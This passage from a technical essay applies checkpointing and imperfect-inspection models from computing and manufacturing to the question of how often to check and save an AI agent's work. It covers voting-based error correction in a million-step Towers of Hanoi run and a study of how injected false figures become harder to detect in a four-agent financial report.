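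T(k) also relies on every attempt having the same chance of success, but Zhao and colleagues show that if the error rate of each step stays between two bounds, whatever has happened before, the expected cost stays between the values of T(k) at those bounds. With checks every fifth step and an error rate that varies between 2% and 5%, the expected cost of the twenty-step run would be between 26.6 and 31.0. The upper bound must also hold after a rollback, which it would not if the agent kept repeating the mistake it had just made.

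### When the check costs more the more it reads

The square-root rule depends on a check costing the same however many steps it covers. If a check instead costs 0.2 for each step it reads, checking five steps still costs 1, and the total for checking every fifth step stays at 27.9. But a check after every step now costs only 0.2, and the total falls to 24.7.

For any check of this kind, with a cost of h per step read, the cost per step of the run is

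(1 + h) × (1 − e)^(−k).

The first factor doesn't depend on k, since the agent reads every step once regardless of how the checks divide them. Longer intervals only add to the work the agent has to redo, so the best interval is k = 1.

Many checks have a fixed cost plus a cost that grows with the number of steps they read. Zhao and colleagues show that the square-root rule still holds for these checks, with a smaller c. If a check of k steps costs v + hk, the best interval is the one for a fixed cost of v/(1 + h). Suppose a check costs 0.5 plus 0.1 for each step it reads. Checking five steps again costs 1, but the best interval in the twenty-step run is now four steps instead of five, with a total of 27.7.

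A test suite is the clearest example of a check that takes an agent a fixed amount of time. It might take ten minutes whether the agent has changed one file or twenty since the last run. Other checks that look only at the result, such as building a program or comparing a total with a bank statement, also take a fixed time. All of these checks belong at intervals. Few of them are perfect, because they miss mistakes that leave no trace in the result.

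A language model that rereads the agent's work is closer to the proportional case, because providers charge by the amount of text and a longer transcript costs more to read. Part of the cost is still fixed, since the model has to read its instructions and the task description every time. If these are short, the model should check every step or every few steps. If they include a long specification, the fixed cost may be larger than the rest, and the checks should be further apart.

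If the model rereads the entire run at each check, instead of only the steps since the last check, each check involves more reading than the one before. At 0.05 per step read, checking after every step brings the total for the twenty-step run to 31.4, because the model keeps rereading the early steps. The best even spacing is a check every fourth step, which brings the total to 26.0. Placing checks closer together at the start, when there is less to reread, and further apart at the end lowers the total a little more.

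Providers can reduce the cost of rereading by caching the processed form of a prompt and reusing it when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. On chained maths problems, Zhao and colleagues found that resending the full history at every step took 11 times as much input as sending only what the step needed, or about 3 times as much after allowing for caching. A checker benefits only if its prompt starts with the same text as an earlier one, so the instructions for the check should come after the transcript.

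The designer of a harness can also turn a proportional check into a fixed one. The check that Zhao and colleagues assume uses only the last accepted state and the current state, so the effort it takes doesn't depend on how many steps lie between them. This works if a mistake along the way always leaves the final state wrong, and if the final state can be checked without seeing how the agent got there. Both conditions hold for arithmetic. Checking a research report may require reading the sources and the notes, and then the effort grows with the number of steps again.

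### Cheap saves and expensive checks

A supercomputer has to copy the memory of thousands of processors, and Aupy and colleagues considered ten minutes a reasonable time for this. An agent usually has much less to save, mostly the text of its conversation and notes, plus any files it has changed. Copying the text takes almost no time, and a version-control system can save just the changes to the files. In the model by Zhao and colleagues, saving is a single write to memory, whereas a check requires another call to a language model. The exceptions are agents that work with large databases or running machines, and agents whose actions cannot be undone by restoring a saved state.

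By the supercomputer engineers' reasoning, an agent should save its work more often than it checks it. Saving after every step adds almost no overhead and protects the run against ordinary crashes, such as a lost connection or a program that runs out of memory. Checks can then follow their own schedule, set by c and e.

Extra saves help less with silent errors. Suppose the agent in the twenty-step run checks its work after steps 10 and 20 and also saves after steps 5 and 15. When a check rejects ten steps of work, the agent checks the state saved halfway and, if that is good, redoes only the last five steps. This lowers the total work for the run from 29.8 to 28.2, which is still slightly more than if the agent checked every fifth step. The extra saves would be more useful if something else, such as an error message, showed roughly where the mistake was, because the agent could then return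 to the right state without more checks.

The number of saved states the harness keeps also matters. In the failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the symptom typically appeared two thirds of the run's length after the error. An agent that saved after every step and kept only the last three states would usually have overwritten the last good state long before anyone noticed a problem. The harness should keep the last state that passed a check until a newer one passes, however many unchecked states it saves in between.

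## Inspectors who make mistakes

The shortest-route calculation works only if every item that inspectors accept is good. Raviv (2012), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Maximizing the Expected Profit*, made the same assumption for lines that send rejected items back for rework. If inspectors let some defective items through, the chance that an accepted item is defective depends on every earlier stage and inspection.

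Eppen and Hurst (1974), in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*, dealt with this by using p, the probability that an item is defective, as the state of the calculation. Each stage of work raises p, and each inspection that the item passes lowers it. Each decision depends on the item's past only through p.

### How far an accept lowers the probability

Bayes' rule gives the new probability after an inspector accepts the item:

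p′ = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − a)].

The probability p′ that an accepted item is defective is the chance that the item is defective and the inspector misses the defect, divided by the chance that the inspector accepts the item, rightly or wrongly. If the next stage spoils a share e of good items, the probability rises to p′ + (1 − p′)e.

The same rule applies to the twenty-step run. A five-step segment is wrong with probability 14.1%, so about 141 of every 1,000 segments are wrong. A check with d = 80% and a = 5% accepts 28 of these, along with 816 of the 859 correct ones. Among accepted segments, the probability of an error is 28/844, or 3.3%, down from 14.1%. The check rejects the other 156 segments, but 43 of those were correct, so more than a quarter of the rework is unnecessary.

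The rule is simpler when written in terms of odds, the probability that the work is wrong divided by the probability that it is right. An accept multiplies these odds by (1 − d)/(1 − a), which is 0.21 for this check and zero for a perfect one.

### The shape of the cheapest policy

Eppen and Hurst showed that, at every stage, the lowest expected cost is a piecewise linear and concave function of p, meaning that its graph consists of straight lines and bends only downwards. Any fixed plan for the remaining stages has one expected cost if the item is good and another if it is defective, so the plan's expected cost plotted against p is a straight line between those two values. The factory picks the cheapest plan for each p, so its expected cost always follows the lowest of several straight lines.

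An invented example shows this. At one station, a factory can run a quick test that costs 2 and catches half of the defective items. Just before shipping, it can run a thorough test that costs 10 and catches every defective item. Neither test rejects good items, scrapping is free, and nothing happens to the items between the two tests. Shipping a defective item costs 100.

| Tests | Cost if the item is good | Cost if it is defective | Cheapest when p is |
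|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 100 | below 4% |
| Quick test only | 2 | 52 | 4% to 16% |
| Thorough test only | 10 | 10 | 16% to 40% |
| Both | 12 | 7 | above 40% |

At each stage, there is usually one range of p where the factory should inspect and one where it should not, but Eppen and Hurst found exceptions. In the invented example, the quick test is worth running when p is between 4% and 16% or above 40%. Between 16% and 40%, the factory will run the thorough test anyway, and the quick test would remove too few items beforehand to justify its cost. Checking whenever the work looks doubtful enough is therefore a reasonable rule for a single check, but it can fail when a better check comes later.

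### Batches, and how strict to be

The probability p describes one item. Hurst (1973), in *Imperfect Inspection in a Multistage Production Process*, had already worked out how a whole batch behaves. When inspection is imperfect, the factory has to track two numbers, the good items and the defective items still on the line. Hurst showed that their joint distribution is the product of two binomial distributions that are not independent. This gives the probability of every possible mix of good and defective items, which an average does not. If a factory inspected batches of 100 items with the error rates of the five-step segment, it would let through 2.8 defective items per batch on average, and none in only about 6% of batches.

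So far, d and a have been constants, but many tests produce a measurement, and someone has to choose the limit beyond which an item fails. A stricter limit raises both d and a. In Chevalier and Wein's circuit-board model, the best limit is the measurement at which the chance that the item is defective equals the cost of repair divided by the cost of letting a defect continue down the line. Repair costs the same whether or not the defect is real, because a technician has to rule out every possible cause before declaring a false alarm.

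A language model that scores an agent's work can follow a similar rule. At the last check of the twenty-step run, redoing a five-step segment until it passes takes about 7 steps and still leaves a 3.3% chance of an error. If delivering wrong work is as bad as spending 100 extra steps, the model should reject a segment once the chance of an error exceeds about 10%. If it is only as bad as spending 20 extra steps, the limit is about 39%. The rule requires scores that match real probabilities, which the model's raw scores may not.

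### Residual error with one check or several

Let e_k be the chance that a segment of k steps is wrong, which is 1 − (1 − e)^k. By Bayes' rule, the residual error of a segment that has passed one check is

e_k(1 − d) / [e_k(1 − d) + (1 − e_k)(1 − a)].

If the agent runs t checks on the same segment and goes on only if all of them accept, the powers of t replace the single factors:

e_k(1 − d)^t / [e_k(1 − d)^t + (1 − e_k)(1 − a)^t].

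Each check multiplies the odds of an error by 0.21. In the twenty-step run, the residual error is 15.0% after a single check at the end, 3.6% after two checks and 0.8% after three. If the agent stops checking at the first rejection, the expected work rises from 34.5 steps with one check to about 42 with two and about 47 with three.

This formula holds only if the checks are independent given the true state of the work. If one check misses an error, that must not make the next check more likely to miss it. Two readings by the same model with the same instructions may easily break this condition. A later section covers evidence that two checks miss the same errors.

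Even a small blind spot can greatly increase the residual error. Suppose 10% of the errors are invisible to every check, and each check catches eight ninths of the rest, so that d is still 80%. Two checks at the end of the twenty-step run then leave a residual error of 9.4% instead of 3.6%. A third check lowers it only to 9.0%, and a fourth raises it slightly, because it rejects more correct runs and finds almost no new errors.

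### The twenty-step run with a fallible check

The table shows the formula's results for several placements of the fallible check. Each check judges only the steps since the last accepted state, so each error has only one chance to be caught. The run is wrong if any accepted segment is wrong. The last column shows the work divided by the chance that the result is correct.

| Check placement | Expected work | Residual error | Work per correct result |
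|---|---|---|---|
| After step 20 only | 34.5 | 15.0% | 41 |
| Every tenth step | 29.2 | 13.5% | 34 |
| Every fifth step | 28.4 | 12.7% | 33 |
| Every step | 43.1 | 12.2% | 49 |

Checking every fifth step still takes the least work, as it did under T(k), which assumes a perfect check. Checking only at the end takes less work than it would with a perfect check (38.6 steps) because the imperfect check lets some wrong runs through instead of sending them back.

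Using twenty times as many checks lowers the residual error by less than three percentage points. The spacing of checks mainly changes how much work the agent has to redo. The detection rate d affects the residual error much more, because at d = 80% an error that goes through one check has a 20% chance of being missed, wherever the check is. With checks every fifth step, raising d from 80% to 95% cuts the residual error from 12.7% to 3.4% and adds less than one step of work.

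Repeating the check has a similar effect if the checks are independent. Two checks after every fifth step reduce the residual error to 2.9% for 35.1 steps of work. A single check at the end takes about as much work but leaves five times the error. The second check after every fifth step is worth adding if delivering wrong work is worse than doing about 67 extra steps of work.

### Inspectors whose accuracy varies

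Ballou and Pazer (1982), in *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy*, measured factories by the cost per good unit that the customer accepts, much like the table's last column. They distinguished predictable inspectors, whose error rates are known and constant, from erratic inspectors, whose performance varies at random.

Under certain conditions, the predictable level of inspector error strongly affected the number of stations, their placement and the cost per good unit. Variability in that error hardly mattered in the systems modelled. This suggests that a planner should first establish how accurate the inspectors are on average, and worry less about how much their accuracy varies.

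The same is true of the twenty-step run. Suppose the checker catches every error in half the runs and only 60% in the other half, for an average of 80%. With a check every fifth step, the residual error is 0% in one half and 23.5% in the other, or just under 12% overall, compared with 12.7% for a checker that always catches 80%. Expected work is practically unchanged. But the two halves are very different for someone who has to rely on a single result, who would benefit from knowing how well the checker was working in that run.

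### When later checks can see earlier errors

A test suite may expose a mistake that an earlier check missed. Suppose every check in the twenty-step run examines all the work so far and has an independent 80% chance of noticing an error, however old it is. An error in the first segment would then get past four checks only 0.16% of the time.

This helps only if the agent rolls back far enough. The last accepted state already contains the old error, so an agent that returns there can't remove the error by redoing the latest segment. The check keeps rejecting the segment until it misses the error, which takes five attempts on average. With checks every fifth step, residual error stays at 12.7%, and the expected work rises from 28.4 to 32.9 steps. Returning to the start of the run after every rejection lowers the residual error to 4.4% but raises the expected work to 40.2 steps.

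In *Partial Detectors Versus Replication To Cope With Silent Errors*, Benoit, Herault and colleagues (2025) objected to the common assumption that a test is equally likely to catch an error whenever it runs. In many numerical programs, an error grows as the calculation continues, so it becomes easier to detect. Their model assumes that a test always finds an error within a known number of iterations, D.

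The simplest version of their method works in segments of D − 1 iterations and keeps two saved states. If the test at the end of a segment passes, the state saved at the start of that segment must be good, because any error in it would have shown by then. The computer can then delete the older saved state and save the current one. If the test fails, the computer returns to the older saved state, because the newer one might contain an error that the previous test couldn't yet detect.

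In the twenty-step run, returning to the older of two saved states reduces the residual error to 5.7% for 37.0 steps of work. Some errors still get through because, unlike in the computer model, there is no point after which an error is certain to show. Occasionally an error also gets into the older state, and the agent may then spend a long time redoing sound work. A harness could limit this by going back further after repeated rejections.

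### Cheap checks between full ones

Engineers call a test that finds only some of the errors a partial verification. One such test flags values in a simulation that are implausible given their neighbours. It catches about half of the errors and takes almost no computing time. The repeating patterns in the earlier work by Aupy and colleagues used only verifications that catch every error.

*Assessing the Impact of Partial Verifications Against Silent Data Corruptions* (Cavelan, Raina and colleagues, 2015) combines full and partial verifications. Its pattern has several partial verifications, then a full verification followed by a save. If any verification finds an error, the computer goes back to the last save. The partial verifications save time by catching some errors before the computer reaches the end of the pattern. They don't make the final result more accurate, since the full verification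 catches every error.

An error that occurs in one segment gets past the next j partial verifications with probability (1 − d)^j, again assuming that each verification has an independent chance of catching it. Cavelan and colleagues used this to calculate how much work an error destroys on average, and then the best positions for the partial verifications. The first and last segments should be the longest, and each segment in between should be d times as long.

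This makes sense because the first partial verification can catch only errors from the first segment, while later ones can also catch errors that earlier ones missed. It is therefore worth delaying the first one until there is more to find. A partial verification shortly before the end of the pattern saves little because the full verification will soon catch everything. If the partial verifications were perfect, all the segments would have the same length.

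Let P be the cost of a partial verification, F that of a full one and S that of a save. When errors are rare, partial verifications pay for themselves if

d/(2 − d) > 2P/(S + F).

When several partial verifications are available, the best one has the highest ratio of d/(2 − d) to P, where d is the fraction of errors it catches and P is the time it takes. Cavelan and colleagues give an example in which an error strikes about every nine hours, a save takes 600 seconds and a full verification takes 300. The designer can choose a 20-second test that catches 50% of errors, a 30-second test that catches 80% or a 50-second test that catches 90%. The 30-second test is best, and the computer should run it five times per pattern, with 1,411 seconds of work in the first and last segments and 1,128 in each of the others. The overhead falls from 33.8% to 28.6%, which saves about one hour for every twenty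 hours of work.

Partial verifications are not always useful. Cavelan and colleagues varied the test's running time and accuracy over a wide range and found a benefit in about 40% of combinations in this setting, and in about 60% where saves and full verifications were faster. A test that caught only 10% of errors gave practically no benefit. *Which Verification for Soft Error Detection?* (Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, 2015) examines how to choose among many methods that differ in running time and accuracy.

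The pattern could suit an agent whose full check takes a lot of work, for example because a person has to do it. With a single perfect check at the end that takes as much work as 10 steps, the twenty-step run takes the equivalent of 55.2 steps on average, as calculated earlier. Adding a small check after steps 5, 10 and 15, which takes as much work as 0.2 steps and catches half of the errors, reduces the average to 46.6, even though every rejection sends the agent back to the start. Much of the reduction comes from the person checking fewer bad runs.

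False alarms reduce the benefit of checking. According to Benoit and colleagues, an earlier paper proved that a computer should never use partial detectors that sometimes raise false alarms. Such models usually treat errors as very rare, so false alarms could easily outnumber real ones, but agents make mistakes much more often. If each quick check in the example also rejected 5% of correct work, the run would take 50.0 steps, still fewer than with the final check alone.

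The perfect final check is harder to provide. Benoit and colleagues call perfect detectors "more a perspective than an actual proposal". The general alternative for computers is to run each segment at least twice and continue once two results agree. This assumes that two errors never produce the same wrong result. That assumption seems unsafe when the same language model makes both attempts.

### Errors that each step inherits

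In the models above, a check that finds an error sends the work back. In a team of agents, each agent may instead check what it receives from the one before and then add its own work. Anand and Singh (2026) modelled a long chain of this kind in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*. Each step introduces a new error with probability g. Its check catches and removes an inherited error with probability r, but can't catch an error that the step itself has just made.

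If m is the share of work that is wrong before a step, the share afterwards is

g + (1 − g)(1 − r)m.

When the share stops changing from one step to the next, it equals

g / (g + r − gr).

With g = 10%, the share of work that is wrong settles at 36% if checks catch 20% of inherited errors (r = 20%), and at 16% if they catch 60%. It settles faster when the checks are better. With r = 60%, it is 15.5% after five steps. With r = 20%, it is 29% after five steps and just under 36% after 25. Without checks, 41% of the work is wrong after five steps and 93% after 25, and the share approaches 100%.

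Even with perfect checks, a share g of the work is wrong because the latest step is still unchecked, so checking the last step's output is still worthwhile. With the twenty-step run's figures, g = 3% and r = 80%, about 3.7% of the work would be wrong in the long run. This is much lower than the 12.2% for a check after every step in the earlier table, because here every later check has another chance to remove an old error. The model is optimistic about these corrections, since it counts the effort of checking but not of correcting the error.

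Anand and Singh compared the formula with simulations of 72 combinations of g and r, each with 200,000 units of work. The largest difference was 0.3 percentage points. The simulations follow the same assumptions as the formula, so they are a check on the algebra and the code but not evidence about real agents. The paper's only test with language models consisted of nine requests, including four small tasks that the model solved with and without a self-check.

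In another simulation, groups of eight agents sometimes made errors at the same moment because of a shared cause. This barely changed the average share of wrong work. Its main effect, as with the erratic inspectors, was to concentrate failures in some groups.

### A check whose own tool has degraded

A check can become less reliable without any visible sign. For example, after a faulty installation, a test command might skip most of its tests and still report no failures. Anand and Singh modelled a tool that switches at random between a healthy and a degraded state. The controller can't observe the state directly. It can skip the check, use a cheap test that depends on the tool, ask an independent reviewer at twice the test's price, or use a robust check that the tool doesn't affect, at more than four times the test's price.

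At each step, the controller receives a noisy warning signal and uses Bayes' rule to update its belief that the tool has degraded. In the main example, the signal appears in 90% of steps when the tool is degraded and 2% when it is healthy, and degradation cuts the cheap test's detection rate by 80%. The controller should use the cheap test while its belief is below about 0.345 and the robust check above that.

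This policy left an error in 13.7% of the work, compared with 18.3% for the best fixed mixture of checks with the same total cost. The advantage disappeared when the signal carried no information or when the degraded test was still the best choice. Ballou and Pazer's finding that variability hardly matters applied to a plan that didn't respond to it. A controller can make use of variable accuracy when it can detect the variation and has another check to switch to.

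The switching point depends on costs and detection rates that Anand and Singh set by hand. They also assume that the choice of check doesn't affect later errors or signals, so the controller can treat each step separately. In a real agent run, an error that a degraded test misses becomes part of the input to the next step, so it would probably make sense to switch to the robust check sooner.

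## Guarding every step: a million-step Towers of Hanoi run

Engineers who have no perfect test for a calculation can repeat it until two results agree, then continue. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to a language model on a task of more than a million steps. Its system, MAKER, has the model answer every step several times and accepts the answer that leads the vote by a large enough margin.

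### The puzzle

Towers of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, and may not put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 1,048,575 for twenty. According to Meyerson and colleagues, the models Apple researchers tested in 2025 usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but their success rate dropped to zero beyond that.

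With twenty disks, even a tiny error rate will usually spoil the solution. A model that makes one mistake in every 1,000 moves would finish without an error about once in 10^455 attempts. One mistake in every million moves would still spoil the solution 65% of the time. For a 95% chance of success, the model could make no more than about one mistake in 20 million moves.

### One move per call

Each call to the model covers a single move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of every disk and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The model returns its move and the new positions, and the next call receives nothing else from the run so far.

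The harness requests several answers to the same prompt. It discards any answer that is malformed or too long and requests another. Each remaining answer is a vote, and votes count together only if the answers match exactly. The harness accepts the first answer to lead every other by a fixed number of votes, w. (The paper uses k for this lead, but k here is the interval between checks.) With w = 3, three matching answers settle the step, but if one of the first three differs, the step needs at least five.

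MAKER checks a step by repeating it and voting on the answers. Each repeat takes as much work as the original step, so c is 1. Nothing outside the vote establishes whether a move is correct. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) classes this voting as random redundancy, rather than a rule that certifies a result.

Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any particular wrong one. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) proves that in ordinary votes, where the most popular answer wins, the right answer almost certainly loses given enough votes if some wrong answer is more likely.

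### How large the lead must be

Meyerson and colleagues make a pessimistic assumption, that all wrong answers to a step are identical and so never split their vote. Each answer for a candidate then multiplies the odds that it is right by (1 − e)/e, and each answer against it divides them by the same amount. Only the lead matters, and a candidate that wins by w votes is right with probability

1 / (1 + [e/(1 − e)]^w).

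If one call covers k steps, a run of n steps has n/k votes to get right, and its chance of success is

(1 + [e/(1 − e)]^w)^(−n/k).

With one step per call and e = 0.1%, a lead of two gives the million-step run a 35% chance of success, and a lead of three gives it 99.9%. With e = 1%, a lead of three gives 34% and a lead of four gives 99%. Even a model that gets one move in ten wrong would need a lead of only eight to have a chance above 95%.

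Solving for w gives the lead needed for a chance q of getting the whole run right, rounded up to a whole number:

w = ln(q^(−k/n) − 1) / ln(e/(1 − e)).

The required lead grows with the logarithm of n, because raising the lead by one vote allows a run (1 − e)/e times as long, or 999 times at e = 0.1%. At that error rate, a lead of three would be enough for runs of up to about 51 million steps. Each step takes about w/(1 − 2e) answers on average, barely more than w when errors are rare, so the total number of answers is proportional to n log n.

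### Several moves per call

When one call covers k steps, two answers match only if they agree on all k. The likeliest rival of the right answer has a mistake in one place, and its odds against the right answer are still e/(1 − e), so the required lead hardly changes. But most of the other wrong answers match nothing, and the harness has paid for them. Measured in steps of work, the cost of the run is about

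n × w / [(1 − e)^(k−1) × (1 − 2e)].

The cost grows exponentially with k, though slowly at first. At e = 0.1% and a lead of three, ten steps per call would cost about 1% more than one, and 100 would cost 10% more. Using 1,000 steps per call would cost 2.7 times as much as using one, and 10,000 would cost 22,000 times as much.

According to the formula, the best interval is one step per call. The same is true for any other check that takes work proportional to the number of steps it covers. In the twenty-step run, voting at every step with a lead of two would take 42.5 steps of work and leave a residual error of 1.9%. Voting on five-step segments would take about 48 steps of work. Two fallible checks after every fifth step would take only 35.1, with a residual error of 2.9%, but they require a checker that can judge five steps for the work of one. Both residual errors assume independent mistakes.

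The formula leaves out the fixed cost of reading the rules and the strategy in every call. If reading them cost half as much as a move, the square-root rule would give about 22 moves per call at e = 0.1%, and the total cost would be 30% lower than with one move per call.

That estimate assumes that the model makes no more mistakes per move when it writes out 22 moves in a row. Meyerson and colleagues argue that models become less reliable as they produce more text. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) weighs this effect against the success lost at each handover between calls. In its model, splitting a task helps only if the error rate depends on the length of the context. Even when the rate rises with length, one step per call may be too short. In one example, one step per call never beat a single long call, but two steps per call did on every task of 28 steps or more. The best interval therefore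 depends on how quickly the error rate rises with length, and the case for single moves is weaker when that rise is slow.

### The run itself

Because the strategy determines the correct move at every step, Meyerson and colleagues could measure error rates without a full run. They tested several models on a random sample of steps, giving them the correct starting positions for each. Error rates stayed stable as the number of disks grew, and small models that answer without a long reasoning phase did about as well as more advanced ones.

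OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini had the lowest projected cost of the proprietary models, by thousands of dollars, even though o3-mini made the fewest mistakes and gpt-4.1-nano had the lowest price. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have cost still less, but the service that hosted it was less reliable. Over more than a million steps, a more expensive reasoning model would have cost more than gpt-4.1-mini even if it never made a mistake.

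For answers of ordinary length, the error rate was on the order of 1 in 1,000. Meyerson and colleagues aimed for a 95% chance of success, which required a lead of three. Their formula gives the same lead for any error rate between about 1 in 4,500 and 1 in 270. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the run would need about 3.15 million valid answers.

The system got all 1,048,575 moves right. The number of undecided moves fell exponentially after the third round of votes, so nearly all of the cost came from the first three rounds. A weaker rule, under which the first candidate to reach three votes wins, would also have solved the puzzle. This was only one run, but it is strong evidence that voting made errors very rare, because the run would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding if more than about three in every million accepted moves had been wrong.

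### Answers that go wrong in the same way

Before the run, Meyerson and colleagues had gpt-4.1-mini answer the same 10,000 moves twice, and no move was wrong both times. This is limited evidence that the errors are independent. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, each pass would contain only about ten mistakes, so even if each had a one in ten chance of recurring, the two passes would often share none.

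Some mistakes did recur in the full run. If errors had been independent, the first two answers would both have been wrong on only one or two of the million moves. The actual number was much higher when the harness accepted long answers, and especially when it repaired badly formatted ones to extract a move.

Discarding both kinds of answer removed some of these coincidences. Answers longer than about 700 tokens, the word fragments models read and write, were wrong about 10% of the time. In one of them, the model overlooked that disk 1 was lying on disk 2, found three legal moves where there should have been one, and kept rechecking them until it reached the length limit. These long answers were so rare that discarding them barely changed the average error rate. But Meyerson and colleagues suspect that an odd answer means the model started off in an unusual way, which would make its mistakes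 less likely to be independent. If a share v of the answers survives the filter, the number of calls rises by a factor of 1/v.

The filter missed some errors. Move 10,241 took 18 votes, far more than any other move. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but in some answers the model read one list backwards, mistook disk 14 at the bottom for the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto it. These answers gave the same wrong move but recorded the resulting positions in two different ways, which split their votes. The right answer won, and its lead kept growing when Meyerson and colleagues later drew more answers. The filter accepted the wrong positions because it checked only that each disk from 1 to 20 appeared exactly once. If it had also checked that no disk lay on a smaller one, it would have rejected both versions.

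### Objections and replies

One objection to the experiment is that a short program can solve the whole puzzle. Brooker (2025) made a related point in *LLMs as Parts of Systems*, before MAKER appeared. He had asked a coding agent, Kiro, to build a Towers of Hanoi game, and thought it clear that systems built with language models had been able to play such games for several model generations. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they use the puzzle to measure how a model performs over very long sequences of steps, and that solving it is not the point. This is a good defence of the experiment, but a task wouldn't need voting if a simple program could check each move.

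They also anticipated the objection that real tasks can usually tolerate a few mistakes. They answered that requiring zero errors exposes rare kinds of mistake that people might otherwise overlook, and that some safety-critical systems do need to be error-free.

The prompt also supplied the strategy, so the model never had to plan. Meyerson and colleagues did this to separate execution from planning. Most of them work at Cognizant, whose announcement, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), names planning and generating ideas as the next step. The researchers also tried a more general version on multiplication. Some agents split a problem into two simpler ones, others solved the parts, and votes decided between the proposed splits and answers. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. That is encouraging, although multiplication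 also has a single right answer and well-known ways to divide the work.

Most tasks people give agents have many acceptable answers. Two good paragraphs or two working programs will rarely match word for word, so exact voting may never produce a winner. Even in Towers of Hanoi, whether each step has a single right move depends on the rules. *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025) counts only illegal moves as errors and accepts solutions that aren't the shortest, so several moves may be right at the same point. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could decide whether two answers are equivalent, but acknowledge that the matching could fail. The vote would then depend on the kind of fallible judge it was supposed to replace.

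Finally, the model needs only the positions of the twenty disks and the previous move to choose the next move. An agent that repairs software may need to know why it rejected an approach fifty steps earlier, and a short summary may leave this out. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems can't be split into small enough steps.

### A puzzle where voting fails

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested the same kind of voting on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of n pieces swap places on a line by sliding and jumping. Solving it takes only (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 255 for n = 15. They too gave the model the best strategy and had it make one move per call.

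In Towers of Hanoi with up to twelve disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had error rates of at most 8% on every move. In Checkers Jumping, most moves had almost no errors, but on a few the model was wrong more than half of the time and usually made the same mistake. More votes don't help on such moves. When an answer needed a lead of three votes to win, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle in 100% of runs for n = 14, in none for n = 15 and in 96% for n = 16. Length can't explain the failures at n = 15, since the longer runs at n = 16 nearly always succeeded. Milder correlation between votes also limits voting. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand votes concentrate no better than about ten independent ones.

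As a remedy, Pushkin and Abbé propose looking further ahead when the answers differ. If several single-move answers are identical, the harness accepts them. Otherwise the model writes out the next eight moves, starting from the current position and from the one before it, and the harness discards sequences that contradict the moves already made. It then chooses the current move by a vote among the remaining sequences. A wrong move can lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it within the same answer.

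This raised o4-mini's success rate for n = 12 from 16% with plain voting to 56%, and GPT-5.2's for n = 15 from zero to 100%. Plain voting did better for n = 14 with a Qwen model, solving every run while the new method solved 84%. Looking eight moves ahead slightly lowered o4-mini's average accuracy but improved it on the hardest moves, so the best number of steps per answer can differ from one step to the next. The method looks further ahead only when answers disagree, so it would accept a mistake that every answer shares. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models struggled with largely different moves, which suggests drawing the votes from more than one model.

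## A four-agent financial report whose errors became harder to see

In most of the calculations so far, a check has the same chance of catching an error however old the error is. The exception was the numerical program whose errors grow until a test is certain to find them. Errors can also become harder to find with time. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) put false figures into the work of a chain of four agents and measured how well two detectors found them after each agent finished.

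### The agents and the false figures

A chain of four agents writes a report on a company's finances. A researcher extracts figures from the company's official filings, and an analyst uses those figures to calculate yearly changes and ratios. A writer turns the results into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a reviewer checks that the prose is consistent. Each later agent receives only the previous agent's text, so only the researcher sees the filings.

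Singh and Pawar used 140 questions from FinanceBench, a public set of questions and numerical answers about real filings. After the researcher agent finished, a program altered two or three figures per question, 346 in all. It moved dollar amounts and other large numbers up or down by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. The other agents then worked from the altered text.

The two detectors examined the text after each stage. One was a model judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had to flag suspicious claims by reasoning alone, without access to the filings. The other was a matching program that compared the numbers with the reference answers, the supporting passages and the researcher's text before the alterations. A real harness wouldn't have that earlier text, and Singh and Pawar treat the program's results as an upper limit on detection.

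The agents ran on GPT-4o mini in the detection test and Gemini 2.5 Flash in a second test of where to place checks, both models well behind the 2026 frontier. This matters less here than in a study of how often agents make mistakes, because a program introduced all the mistakes.

### Detection after each stage

| Text examined | Model judge | Matching program | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
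| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Singh and Pawar illustrate the decline with Boeing's cost of goods sold. The true figure is $63.1 billion and the false one is $71.2 billion. Anyone with the filing can check the raw figure. The analyst calculates a yearly increase of 8.3% from it, and a checker has to find both inputs and redo the calculation to test that percentage. The writer puts the percentage in a sentence about rising costs and supply-chain trouble, and the reviewer approves the sentence because it agrees with the rest of the text.

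Detection fell most after the analyst worked on the figures, by 11.6 points for the judge and 18.8 for the program. It fell another 7 or 8 points after the writer worked on them, and barely changed after the reviewer, who only edits. What the agents do to an error therefore seems to matter more than how many of them have handled it.

Part of the decline may be harmless, because a short report leaves out many of the analyst's figures and a detector can't flag a figure that is no longer there. In the placement test, with no checks, 92.2% of the false figures were still in the analyst's text, but only 65.9% were in the writer's. Singh and Pawar don't give these percentages for the detection test.

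In the table, the two detectors together found 97.7% of the false figures in the researcher's text, exactly the share that two independent detectors with these rates would find. In the final report they found 76.3%, while independent detectors would have found 84%. Both detectors would miss any false figure that the writer dropped or worded in a way neither could detect, which could explain the gap.

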